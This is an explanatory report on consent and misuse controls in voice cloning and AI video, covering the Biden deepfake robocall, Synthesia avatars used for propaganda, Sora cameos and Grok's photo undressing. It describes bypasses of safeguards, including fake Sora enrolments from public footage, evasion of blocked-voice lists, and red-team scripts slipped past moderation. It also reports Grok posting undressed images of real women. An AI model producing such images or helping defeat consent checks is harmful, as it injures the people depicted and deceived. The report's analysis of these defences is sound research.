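At 8:57 a.m. on 20 January 2024, three days before the New Hampshire primary, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance who knew how to use AI tools. The script told Democrats to save their votes for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. Kramer included the word "malarkey" because he considered it Biden's catchphrase. The acquaintance made the audio with ElevenLabs and returned two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid the acquaintance $150.

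The acquaintance was Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician. He said the audio took less than 20 minutes and cost $1 to make (Tuquero, 2024, *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*).

Kramer gave the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays messages to lists of phone numbers. He told it to show, as the caller ID, the number of a former state Democratic Party chair who was leading an effort to get voters to write in Biden's name. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, the company had made 9,581 calls. Recipients began calling the number back, and the former chair reported the robocalls to the state attorney general's office the next morning.

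Kramer said that Carpenter hadn't known how Kramer would use the recording. If that is true, Carpenter might have honestly answered a question about its purpose without mentioning the robocall.

### How investigators traced the call and the audio

Investigators followed the calls through the phone network. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified Lingo Telecom as the first carrier for some of these calls. Lingo named its customer, Life Corp. Life then identified Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, and its client, Kramer. Life's response to the FCC's subpoena is dated 7 February, 17 days after the calls. Kramer had assured Carpenter that nobody could trace a call with a false number.

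Carpenter came forward on 23 February in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) and shared text messages, call logs and payment records. Kramer publicly accepted responsibility three days later.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, had meanwhile concluded that the audio was almost certainly made with ElevenLabs. Its chief executive published the finding on 25 January (Balasubramaniyan (2024), in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall*). Pindrop's researchers removed background noise and silence, cut the recording into 155 pieces of a quarter of a second each, and compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems.

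ElevenLabs' own recognition tool was much less reliable on this recording. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) reports that the tool gave the phone recording a 2% chance of being synthetic or from ElevenLabs, but gave the version Pindrop had cleaned an 84% chance. A moderator on the company's support forum said the tool needed the original file, which someone who receives a phone call never has. Tuquero tested a copy from the attorney general's office in March and also got 2%. Of the four free detection tools Tuquero tried, only one rated the audio as probably AI-generated.

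Murphy and colleagues cite an unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said ElevenLabs traced the recording to its creator and suspended that user. ElevenLabs declined to comment on the case, and it was unclear whether the company had given the user's card details to the authorities.

### The fine, the acquittal and the civil judgment

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. The offence was displaying a false caller number with intent to defraud and cause harm, so Kramer could have faced the same charge if he had hired a human impressionist. Lingo separately agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly. The FCC tightened access to the phone network, not to voice cloning, although in February it had confirmed that existing limits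 on artificial voices in calls also cover AI-generated ones.

New Hampshire charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Kramer admitted arranging the calls but told jurors he had intended them as a warning about AI. Prosecutors argued that the message implied people who voted in the primary could not vote in November, according to Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.

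The League of Women Voters and three voters had more success in a civil suit. Kramer never appeared in court, so the judge entered a default judgment against him, awarded damages to the three voters, and permanently barred him from sending deceptive AI-generated political robocalls. Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo settled.

### Prevention and tracing

The card requirement was already in force when Carpenter made the recording, but it did not prevent the robocall. It may have helped ElevenLabs identify the account, but only after New Hampshire had voted. Suspending the account stopped Carpenter from using it again, but 9,581 calls had already been made. A check that required the speaker to take part would have needed Biden's cooperation, and a list of blocked voices could have prevented the cloning.

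The robocall was also unusually easy to trace. The calls reached thousands of people and many answering machines, several government bodies investigated, and a specialist company analysed the audio. Most victims of phone scams have none of this help. To take invented figures, suppose one victim in ten has a recording, experts can identify the cloning tool in half of those cases, and 80% of the accounts they lead to have genuine payment details. The chance of identifying the user is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%. Each missing piece of evidence makes users less likely to be caught, so requiring payment deters them less.

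*Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, includes accounts from people who received such calls. One person went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 for a grandson who had supposedly been in a car accident. The caller had sounded exactly like the grandson, and the person didn't believe the teller who called it a scam. Accounts like this don't prove that anyone used AI, because frightened relatives mistook strangers' voices for family members' long before cloning existed. But if the caller used a clone, the teller was a more useful safeguard than any record at the cloning company.

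Human moderators could not have reviewed everything either. In January 2024 ElevenLabs had five people working on content moderation, and its users had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If each of the five had spent a working year of about 1,700 hours listening, together they would have heard about 1% of it. Mati Staniszewski, the chief executive, said that 99% of uses were positive. If the other 1% of uses produced 1% of the audio, that would be more than a year of speech.

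### Blocked-voice lists

ElevenLabs introduced its list of "no-go voices" in February 2024, according to GZERO Media, a month before OpenAI recommended such lists to the industry. The list started with candidates for president or prime minister in the US and the UK. Before the US election that November, the company said the list covered hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, and that it took action against users who tried to generate their voices.

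The company uses the list to check whether a voice resembles one it has decided to protect, not whether the speaker agreed to the cloning. Most honest users never notice the check because they don't have to read anything aloud, and the company can apply it to even the quickest and cheapest clones. But it doesn't protect private people whose voices are cloned to scam their relatives.

*Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), a report by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, describes a May 2024 test of six popular voice-cloning services. Researchers tried to make eight politicians say five false statements each, or 40 recordings per service. ElevenLabs blocked 25 of the 40, which were all the attempts with the five American and British politicians. It blocked none of the 15 with the three European Union politicians, and 14 of those were convincing. None of the other five services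 blocked a recording on the basis of whose voice it was. Across all six services, 193 of the 240 attempts produced a convincing fake.

ElevenLabs' results depended heavily on which politicians the company had listed. The group chose exceptionally well-known people, so the test reveals little about whether the list would cover a mayor or a regional candidate.

A longer list protects more people, but it is also more likely to block honest users who happen to sound like someone on it. ElevenLabs doesn't publish its error rates. If it compared each upload with 300 listed voices and used a threshold as loose as PatientDesk's, which wrongly matched 0.45% of pairs, about 74% of ordinary users would match at least one listed voice (1 − 0.9955³⁰⁰). To wrongly block only 1% of users, it would need a false-match rate of about 1 in 30,000 pairs, and a threshold that strict would miss more real copies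 of the listed voices. The calculation treats the comparisons as independent, which they aren't, since a man with a deep voice is unlikely to match any of the women listed. But the company still has to make the threshold stricter as it adds names.

The new rules also ended some legitimate uses. In January 2024 ElevenLabs still allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell that the result was parody. By November it prohibited users from mimicking candidates and elected officials, and from using its tools for any campaigning. ElevenLabs also says it has helped lawmakers "reclaim their voices", which would require an exception for any lawmaker on the list.

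Journalists and testers have bypassed some controls at ElevenLabs and other services. These include ElevenLabs' list of blocked voices, as 404 Media reported in *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*.

### The Consumer Reports study

In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, published a study of six free or cheap voice cloning services. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with four of the services, which only asked users to state that they had the right to clone the voice.

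The table combines those findings with prices from NBC Miami and the results of the 2024 test of politicians' voices.

| Service | Evidence about the speaker, 2025 | Name or email enough for an account? | Price of a clone, 2025 | Convincing fakes of politicians, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Self-attestation | No | $5 | 14 of 40 |
| Speechify | Self-attestation | Yes | Free | 40 of 40 |
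| PlayHT | Self-attestation | Yes | Free | 40 of 40 |
| Lovo | Self-attestation | Yes | Free | Not tested |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Yes | Free | 34 of 40 |
| Resemble AI | Phrase recorded live | No | $1 | Not tested |

Consumer Reports chose the companies to represent a range of practices, so four out of six is not an estimate for the whole industry. The study does show that identifying the user and checking whose voice is being cloned are separate in practice. Descript asked for evidence that the speaker agreed but knew almost nothing about the user, while ElevenLabs took payment but accepted the user's word about the speaker. Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo neither asked for evidence of the speaker's agreement nor took payment.

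Consumer Reports recommended that companies confirm the speaker's consent, for example with a recording of a unique script, and block clones of politicians, celebrities and other influential people. To help investigators trace fraudulent audio, it said companies should collect every customer's credit card number, name and email address, watermark the audio they generate, and offer a tool that recognises that audio. It also recommended that they automatically refuse text containing phrases common in scams, as well as sexual and other harmful content. It said they should consider supervising the cloning themselves instead of selling a do-it-yourself product, limit access to the people who need it, and agree by contract who is liable for misuse.

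ElevenLabs already did several of these things, and the robocall shows how little some of them prevent. A card number and a recognition tool help after misuse has occurred. A filter for scam phrases could stop a fraud in advance, but it could also block an audiobook containing the line "Grandma, I've had an accident." ElevenLabs banned Joyce Esser for mild swearing in her own cloned voice, which shows what can happen when a company applies content rules without considering who is speaking. The researchers cloned a colleague's voice from public audio, and a speaker check would have addressed that most directly.

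Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that ElevenLabs listed customer screening, the blocked-voice list and speaker verification, which it calls "voice CAPTCHA", in its reply. The company also said it was adding signed metadata that identifies its audio as AI-generated. None of these measures addresses the cloning of a private person's voice with a cheap account. ElevenLabs has described speaker verification as a feature of its high-fidelity tool, the blocked-voice list covers public figures, and metadata doesn't help someone listening on the phone. Resemble AI told NBC News that it had "robust safeguards" against impersonation.

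### What has changed since

Speechify has added two of the steps that ElevenLabs and Descript took earlier. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by students at UCLA's law school, describes a new test of the service. By July 2026, Speechify's studio product offered cloning on a plan advertised at $19 a month, but not on the free plan, and gave users a script to read. It still asked them to tick a box to declare they had the right to use the voice.

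The federation's testers cloned a private person and a public figure anyway. They had the voices read scripts based on known scams, including a relative's plea for bail money, and recreated the Biden robocall in a clone of Biden's voice. The federation argues that Speechify's safeguards don't work and that presenting them as protection deceives customers. The complaint, addressed to the Federal Trade Commission and attorneys general, is one side's case against the company. It also cites $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025, but that figure includes scams that involve no AI.

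ElevenLabs now blocks "celebrity and other high risk voices" and requires technological verification for professional clones, according to ElevenLabs' *Safety*. The company does not mention this verification for instant clones. It says it vets all customers when they sign up, monitors content with software and human reviewers, and refers criminal activity to the police.

ElevenLabs' 2026 safety case study in NIST's resource centre for AI links to the company's own usage policy, recognition tool and safety framework for voice agents. In February 2026, ElevenLabs announced a partnership with the UK government on voice AI safety research. Neither the case study nor the partnership requires the company to verify the speaker in an instant clone.

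### Why the cheapest clones have the weakest check

PatientDesk also verifies speakers only for its professional clones. Both companies protect the more accurate clone, but the arrangement also makes commercial sense. Customers who have prepared many minutes of recordings for a professional clone will probably accept reading one more sentence, while those who want an instant clone are paying for speed and often want to use a recording of someone who isn't there to read it.

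ElevenLabs says it tries to maximise friction for bad actors while "maintaining a seamless experience for legitimate users". A speaker check on instant clones would add friction for legitimate users too, and would be a particular problem for dubbing studios working from existing footage and families with old recordings of a patient.

Suppose 100,000 customers pay $5 a month for instant clones, and a speaker check would make 10% of them leave, costing the company $50,000 a month. If the check also prevented ten scams a month that each cost the victim $10,000, it would save $100,000, but the savings would go to people who had never used the service. The company would have a financial reason to leave the check out, even though it would save victims more than it cost the company. These numbers are invented, but the same mismatch exists whenever the person harmed isn't a customer.

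Competition makes it harder for one company to restrict voice cloning on its own. In 2025 a customer who disliked ElevenLabs' card requirement could clone a voice for free at Speechify, PlayHT or Lovo by giving no more than a name or email address. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants binding standards for the whole industry because it expects competition to lead companies to release riskier products.

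Companies can afford some controls despite competition, though. ElevenLabs ended free cloning a few days after its launch, yet by early 2026 it was worth $11 billion and had $500 million in annual recurring revenue, according to *The Voice of AI* (Bajaj and Siegel, 2026). xAI asks members of the public to read a passphrase before they clone a voice in its free console, so a speaker check is technically possible on a cheap product. But xAI has other businesses to support that product, and a small company that sells only voices may find it harder to withstand losing customers.

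Legal liability could change cloning companies' incentives by making them pay for some of the harm. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break US consumer protection law. A likely defence is Section 230, a US law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The Consumer Federation of America replies that a cloning company does more than host recordings, because its own software creates the voice and the audio. The company could answer that the customer chose whose voice to clone and wrote the words.

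## Corporate avatars: Synthesia, HeyGen and consent that did not cover the use

Synthesia, a London company founded in 2017, and its rival HeyGen sell video avatars copied from real people. Both ask for stronger evidence of the person's consent than most cheap voice services do. Even so, actors who had signed contracts with Synthesia and been paid found their avatars presenting political propaganda.

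### From script to presenter

A customer picks a face, a language and a tone, then types a script, and the software generates a video of the presenter, called an avatar, speaking it. Synthesia offers more than 240 avatars. Many of the stock avatars, which any customer can use, are copies of paid actors. *They sold their likeness to AI platforms* (2025), an AFP report in The Star, describes actors spending half a day in front of a green screen, reading from a teleprompter and displaying different emotions. A custom avatar copies a particular person, such as an employee, or shows a person the customer has invented.

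Businesses mostly use avatars for training and internal communication. The drug company Merck KGaA told Fortune (2025) that it used them instead of filming product updates. ServiceNow, a software company that sponsored the issue, said Synthesia had halved production time for 20 videos and saved up to $5,500 on versions for other countries.

### Checks on the face, the customer and the script

Synthesia's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, told Fortune (2024) that users must verify their identity and give consent before making an avatar, and that nobody could clone a person from a YouTube video. Users normally record themselves live on a webcam. The customer must also confirm that the person depicted is old enough and has given free, informed consent. HeyGen says it uses live video verification and verbal passcodes, and it tells customers in its moderation policy to keep evidence of permission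 when they clone another person's voice.

Synthesia checks most customers less closely. Anyone can try the product free, and in an undated submission to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, Synthesia said it still intended to add identity checks for customers. Alexandru Voica, the company's head of corporate affairs, writes in *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (2025) that Synthesia now limits political and news-like videos to enterprise customers with custom avatars, who first go through "extensive security checks".

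Microsoft approves a customer's purpose in advance, including for custom avatars, whereas Synthesia reviews every script. When a customer clicks "Generate", automated classifiers assess the text and pass doubtful cases to human moderators. The moderators consider the topic, the type of avatar and the video's purpose, according to Diaz-Gomes's *Understanding Synthesia's Manual Review Process*. Paying customers can appeal. HeyGen also reviews videos automatically and offers a manual review of rejected ones. It bans all political and election content.

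### The Burkina Faso and Venezuela videos

In late 2022, pro-China accounts posted videos from a fake news outlet called Wolf News. According to The Record's *Deepfake news anchors spread Chinese propaganda on social media*, the research firm Graphika at first thought the presenters were paid actors, then identified them as Synthesia avatars.

Around 23 January 2023, similar videos began spreading on WhatsApp and Facebook in support of Ibrahim Traoré, who had taken power in Burkina Faso in a coup the previous September. One avatar, speaking with an American accent, introduced herself as Alisha, a "Pan-Africanist", and urged people to support "the authorities of the transition". She ended with "Homeland or death. We shall overcome." Synthesia banned the user but would not identify them.

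In February, videos by a supposed news channel called House of News appeared on YouTube. Vice describes one in which an avatar named Noah asked whether Venezuela was "really as destroyed as the media has claimed". Half of the nearly two-minute video was phone footage of someone describing carnival holiday prices. It had 270,000 views. Another avatar accused the opposition leader Juan Guaidó of spending $150 million. The Irish Times (2023) reports that one script concluded that Venezuelans "do not actually feel there is any opposition to the government".

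Presenters on Venezuelan state television played the videos from Twitter posts, as if a foreign news outlet had praised the country. Adrián González, whose organisation Cazadores de Fake News first drew attention to the videos, suspected an organised strategy but could not attribute them to the government. President Nicolás Maduro replied, "It is not artificial intelligence, it is popular intelligence" (The Star, *Venezuela, China, Biden and extraterrestrials*, 2023). In March YouTube suspended five accounts, including House of News, that had shared pro-government misinformation.

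Riparbelli told Vice that the Burkina Faso scripts "do not use explicit language and require deep contextual understanding". He said it was "very difficult to ascertain that this is misinformation" when shown one of the Wolf News videos, according to Semafor's *AI avatars are spreading pro-Venezuela propaganda* (2023). Synthesia did not initially confirm to Vice that the Venezuelan videos broke its rules. Shortly after Vice's article appeared, the company said it had banned the user and was urgently reviewing its moderation.

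In 2025 Voica told AFP that there had been a gap in the company's enforcement on "factually accurate but polarising" content, exaggerated claims and propaganda. That gap explains only part of the failure. The holiday prices may well have been correct, but House of News was not a news organisation and Alisha did not exist. A moderator who checked every sentence of the scripts could have missed the main deception, which was about who was speaking.

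### What the actors had agreed to

Dan Dewhirst, a British actor, discovered that his face had been used in one of the Venezuelan videos. He had taken the job during the pandemic, when acting work was scarce, and had been uneasy about it. Far Out's *How did British actor Dan Dewhirst become the face of Venezuelan political propaganda?* quotes him as saying, "Everything I was worried about has happened but a thousand times worse."

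The avatar of Connor Yeates, another British actor, promoted Traoré. Yeates had signed a three-year contract with Synthesia for €4,600, or about €128 a month, when he was sleeping on a friend's sofa and needed the money.

Both men had agreed to the filming, so a better consent check would not have helped them. Synthesia could later identify the accounts used to make the videos, but nobody had obtained the actors' agreement to these particular scripts. Consent to create an avatar and approval of each use are separate controls, and a company can carry out the first perfectly without having the second.

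Actors could not realistically approve every script themselves. Synthesia's software checked 11.58 million items in 2025. If only a tenth of those used stock avatars, spread evenly over 240 avatars, each actor would have had about 13 to read every day. Instead, the company's moderators refuse scripts on the actors' behalf, so an actor's protection depends on the company's rules and how well it applies them.

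An actor can also exclude categories of use by contract, but only those the actor thinks of and the company accepts. Adam Coy, a New York actor, licensed his face and voice to another company, MCM, for one year for $1,000. His contract ruled out pornography, alcohol and tobacco. A few months later, his partner's mother came across videos in which his avatar claimed to come from the future and predicted disasters, a use the contract did not rule out. The South Korean actor Simon Lee saw his avatar, sometimes dressed as a surgeon, recommend lemon balm tea for weight loss. He told AFP that his contract prevented him from having the videos removed.

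### New rules for stock avatars

After Graphika's findings, Synthesia banned political content with stock avatars and news-like content from accounts without an enterprise plan. Diaz-Gomes, in *Disagreeable Content*, sets out the current rules on news. Only enterprise customers may report on current events, and they must use a custom avatar of a real person. With a stock avatar they can still announce internal news, such as a new recruit. Stock avatars in general must stay neutral and factual, and may not endorse products or express opinions, according to Farley, in *Why can't I use stock avatars for my content?*

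The Burkina Faso and House of News scripts would break several of these rules. A moderator can now refuse the video based on its topic and news format alone, without having to work out whether Venezuela's economy is recovering.

The looser rules for custom avatars make sense for protecting actors, because a customer who uses an employee's face doesn't put an actor's reputation at risk. They protect viewers less, because an employee's avatar can mislead people as easily as an actor's can.

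### Refusals, appeals and outside tests

*Why we're partnering with Cinder* (Voica, 2026) gives the 2025 figures and compares them with those for 2024. The table's percentages of items removed are calculated from these figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked by software | 6.56 million | 11.58 million |
| Removed by software | 314,403 (4.8%) | 841,957 (7.3%) |
| Items reviewed by people | 792,586 | 441,086 |
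| Removed by people | 138,692 (17.5%) | 70,272 (15.9%) |
| Appeals | Over 5,500 | 12,450 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 21.5% | About 31% |

Voica also gives a lower total for human review in 2025, 382,792 items, which would raise the share that people removed to 18.4%.

Most of the removed videos were probably not attempts at serious abuse. Synthesia closed 787 accounts for repeated violations in 2025, about one for every 1,160 removals. Appeals reversed roughly 3,900 decisions, but that is a poor guide to the number of mistakes, because only paying customers can appeal and many people would rather reword a sentence than appeal. The success rate of appeals rose as automated removals more than doubled, which could mean that the software was blocking more legitimate videos. In *New security, privacy, and product policy updates for Synthesia 3.0* (2026), Voica acknowledges that the company deliberately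 made its early filters strict and that they blocked some harmless content.

By August 2024, 10% of Synthesia's staff worked on trust and safety. The company had also hired two specialists from Risky Business Solutions, who spent a month trying to get harmful videos past its moderation. Synthesia's *Navigating the complexities of content moderation* (2024) reports one failure, in which the software flagged a slightly altered script containing COVID-19 misinformation but a human moderator let it through.

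In October 2024 NIST and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a larger test with 30 outside testers. According to Synthesia, they made over 40 attempts to create avatars, and the system blocked every attempt to copy someone without consent. Some testers fed stock footage into the webcam, and others worked in pairs, where one supplied the face and the other the voice. But the testers also made avatars of themselves to confirm that the system accepted honest users. If the 40 attempts included one of these from each tester, only about ten were attempts to impersonate someone. A check that missed a quarter of impostors would still have about a 6% chance of blocking ten in a row.

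The testers also submitted more than 75 harmful scripts, and Synthesia blocked all but one. The exception, written by ChatGPT, explained in an authoritative tone how the response of human cells to sunlight could be used to diagnose cancer.

One miss in 75 is a good result, but a determined user can keep rewording. If each new version independently had a 1-in-75 chance of getting through, there would be about a 49% chance that at least one of 50 versions would succeed. Synthesia makes this harder by banning repeat offenders and refusing refunds. Since early 2026, however, it has let users edit and resubmit rejected videos, which helps honest customers but also makes rewording easier for people trying to evade moderation.

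The Belgian broadcaster RTBF tested several video tools in 2026. According to Voica, Synthesia blocked deepfakes made without consent, political propaganda, racist and xenophobic content, and cryptocurrency investment scams, while several competitors produced all of them. A propagandist can therefore use a competitor if Synthesia refuses. The refusal still protects Synthesia's actors, because the competitor's video will use a different face.

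### A false script in a calm voice

Voica argues that the right time to moderate an AI video is before the software generates it. He contrasts this with social media platforms, which usually remove content after people have seen it. The House of News video, which had 270,000 views, supports his argument. There are also reasons to prefer script review to customer vetting. Vetting happens once and reveals little about what a customer will type a year later, whereas Synthesia reviews every video in the same way. Script review also gives access to small businesses, which Microsoft's managed-customer rule excludes.

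A hypothetical script reads, "The regional government opened a 40-bed clinic on Monday. Residents say waiting times have already fallen." Even if there were no clinic, a moderator in London would have no reason to doubt the script, which contains no insult, slogan or request for money.

Synthesia's current rules should stop this video if it uses a stock avatar, because it reports current events, and they would do so even if the clinic were real. Risky Business Solutions encountered this problem when Synthesia refused an accurate video about current affairs, citing its misinformation policy. The testers' report warned that this explanation could confuse people who don't know the company's rules well. Voica says that even a workplace safety video gets a careful review if it mentions news reports of bad weather near a warehouse.

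Synthesia lets enterprise customers with custom avatars report the news, as long as it is true. In this case, a moderator would have to find out whether the clinic exists. If checking the facts took 20 minutes per item, the 441,086 items that people reviewed in 2025 would have needed about 86 full-time staff. Synthesia is more likely to rely on knowing who the customer is. Its system would then depend on customer vetting to stop plausible falsehoods, although script review was supposed to improve on that vetting.

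Customers can also rephrase propaganda to fit the rules. In *Political Content*, Diaz-Gomes recommends that customers who want to use a stock avatar change "John Doe is one of the greatest leaders in history" to "John Doe is commonly regarded as one of the country's great leaders". The second sentence sounds more neutral, but it is still praise that a supporter of Traoré could have used, and it adds a claim about public opinion that may be false.

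### Later terms for actors and employees

In March 2025 Synthesia described its terms for stock actors in *Synthesia launches talent experience program* (Voica, 2025). Under these terms, actors license their likeness for three years for a flat fee. They can opt out at any time, and the company then deletes the avatar so that customers can't use it in new videos. Customers may not put stock avatars in paid online advertising, and need a separate release for broadcast media. Synthesia also set aside $1 million of its shares for selected actors whose avatars had been popular with customers or had appeared in its marketing.

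The shares reward popular actors but give them no say over scripts. The right to opt out is more useful to someone in Dewhirst's position, although it applies only to new videos, and an actor has to learn about a misuse before reacting to it.

Employees can also lose control of their avatars when they leave a company. The avatar stays in the company's Synthesia workspace unless the employee or an administrator deletes it. If the employee had shared it, former colleagues can keep making new videos with it. The employee can ask Synthesia to delete their data, but a company that wanted real consent would agree with them before filming on what happens to the avatar when they leave.

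Synthesia now also offers avatars of invented people. It bans avatars of celebrities, public figures and dead people, and relies partly on its image-model suppliers to detect attempts to copy a real person. An invented face would have spared Dewhirst, but House of News could still have used one to mislead the same viewers.

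## Sora's cameos and Grok's paywall: face synthesis for the general public

Synthesia sells mainly to businesses and pays the actors whose faces it offers. In the autumn and winter of 2025, two products let the general public create realistic images or videos of friends, strangers and celebrities. OpenAI's Sora app generated short videos with sound, and OpenAI's policy was to show real people only if they had enrolled. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, edited photographs of people without requiring their consent. When users had it digitally undress women in photographs, X first responded by limiting the feature to paying subscribers.

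### Enrolling in Sora

OpenAI launched Sora by invitation on 30 September 2025. The app asked new users to film themselves from several angles and to speak, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that they had to follow instructions designed to prevent impersonation. *OpenAI's Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes* (Ostrovsky, 2025) adds that the app ran a liveness check, a test meant to show that a live person was in front of the camera. The same recording served as evidence of consent and as the material to copy, as in Hugging Face's consent gate.

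OpenAI called the enrolled likeness a cameo. Owners could choose whether it could be used by only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers, or everyone, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's character cameos will let you put pets and original personas*. The app notified owners when someone used their cameo. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that owners could see and delete any video containing their cameo, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could withdraw access at any time.

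These settings gave people more continuing control than a voice-consent check does. A speaker who passes PatientDesk's check doesn't see what the customer later types, whereas the owner of a Sora cameo could inspect each video and withdraw consent. Seeing drafts was especially useful because the owner could delete a video before anyone published it. But users could download videos, and deleting one in the app didn't remove copies posted elsewhere.

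OpenAI tried to keep people who hadn't enrolled out of Sora videos by limiting what users could upload or request. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says the company restricted uploads of realistic pictures of people, restricted all video uploads, and did not support generating videos of public figures from text. A teenager, for example, wasn't supposed to be able to upload a classmate's photo and animate it.

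OpenAI applied extra filters to videos that contained a real person's likeness. It tested its safeguards on thousands of prompts that testers had written to defeat them. For sexual content with a likeness, the safeguards caught 98.4% of the unsafe videos and let through 97.6% of the harmless ones. Sora's system card has no figure for how often the model depicted real people who hadn't enrolled, which would be the most direct measure of whether the consent system worked.

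### Fake enrolments and open permissions

Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, said it got past the enrolment check within 24 hours. Its researchers used public footage of executives and entertainers, such as earnings calls and interviews, and told Ostrovsky that they succeeded with every person they tried. OpenAI replied that they had built "a sophisticated deepfake system" to do it. Ben Colman, Reality Defender's chief executive, said the tools were available off the shelf and that any smart 10th grader could work out which ones to use. Colman's company benefits when people worry about deepfakes, and a perfect success rate means less without the number of attempts. But OpenAI did not dispute that the attack had worked, only how easy it was.

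A false enrolment does more damage than a single video that gets past a filter. Once an impostor has enrolled someone's face, the block on people without a cameo no longer protects that person. The notices and the power to delete also go to the impostor's account, so the real person may never learn that the cameo exists.

Cameos could also be misused when people had enrolled their own faces. The journalist Katie Notopoulos let everyone use her cameo, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. The stranger's profile contained only videos of pregnant women, which she recognised as fetish content. A nudity filter would not flag such a video. In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, Willison doubts that any classifier could protect people from this kind of misuse, because there are so many fetishes.

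Notopoulos had given strangers permission to use her face, but not for the pregnancy video. The actors in propaganda videos made with Synthesia had a similar complaint, though Notopoulos could find the video in the app and delete it. OpenAI later added a stricter setting that limited major changes to the owner's appearance and kept the owner out of embarrassing situations. This setting might have stopped the pregnancy video, but it only protected people who had turned it on.

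### Dead people, actors and fictional characters

Dead people can't record a cameo, and OpenAI initially let users depict them without anyone's permission. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. Fake footage of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and saying racist things spread across social media. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop, as did Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams.

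On 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company was blocking videos of him. OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that families should ultimately control how others use their likenesses. Other estates could ask OpenAI to exclude a person's likeness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

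Living people therefore had to opt in, while users could depict the dead until their representatives objected. OpenAI's free-speech argument has some force, since a satirist or history teacher can't ask Kennedy for permission, and an estate might refuse critical portrayals as well as degrading ones. But an opt-out rule requires the family to find the videos and complain. King's estate got a joint statement with OpenAI within three weeks of the launch, but a less famous person's children might not know whom to contact.

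The actor Bryan Cranston's case was different because OpenAI's rules already required his consent. During the invitation-only launch, users generated his voice and likeness without it, and he told SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. In a joint statement on 20 October with Cranston, OpenAI and three talent-industry bodies, SAG-AFTRA (2025) said that OpenAI's policy had been opt-in from the start and that the company regretted the "unintentional generations". OpenAI promised stronger safeguards. Cranston said he was grateful for both the policy and the improvements (TheWrap, *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*).

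Some users got around Sora's limits on public figures within hours of the launch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that OpenAI acted on videos of figures such as King and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers only after an outcry from estates and the union. OpenAI's existing rule already covered Cranston and needed to be enforced, but King's case required a new one.

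Fictional characters have no face to scan, and studios own them. Hollywood objected that OpenAI had launched Sora without copyright holders' consent. United Talent Agency said in a statement quoted by MPR News (2025) that the future of creative industries depended on controls, protections and fair payment. Sora had allowed portrayals of these characters by default, but within days of the launch OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said rights holders would be able to opt in instead. Disney later agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

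### A looser rule, then closure

OpenAI renamed cameos "characters" after a legal challenge from the company Cameo. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (23 March 2026) announced a second way to put real people into videos. Users could upload photos of family and friends after stating that the people shown had consented.

This was useful to someone who wanted to animate a picture of a grandmother who would never install the app. But OpenAI was relying on self-attestation, the weakest kind of consent check, for the people its original system had protected best. Someone who appeared only in an uploaded photo had no cameo to withdraw. OpenAI tried to compensate with stricter filters than it used for cameo videos, still tighter limits for pictures of children, and watermarks on these videos whenever users shared them.

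The new option lasted about five weeks. OpenAI announced on 24 March that it was closing Sora, and it shut down the app on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said the API would close on 24 September 2026 and that the company would permanently delete users' data after any final chance to export it. An OpenAI spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and a shift towards research for robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Sora had reached a million downloads in under five days, but by January its downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The Disney deal ended before any money was paid.

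None of these reasons involves consent, so the closure isn't evidence that the cameo system failed or was too strict for users.

### How people used Grok to undress others

On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent. They could ask Grok's account to remove a woman's clothes or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

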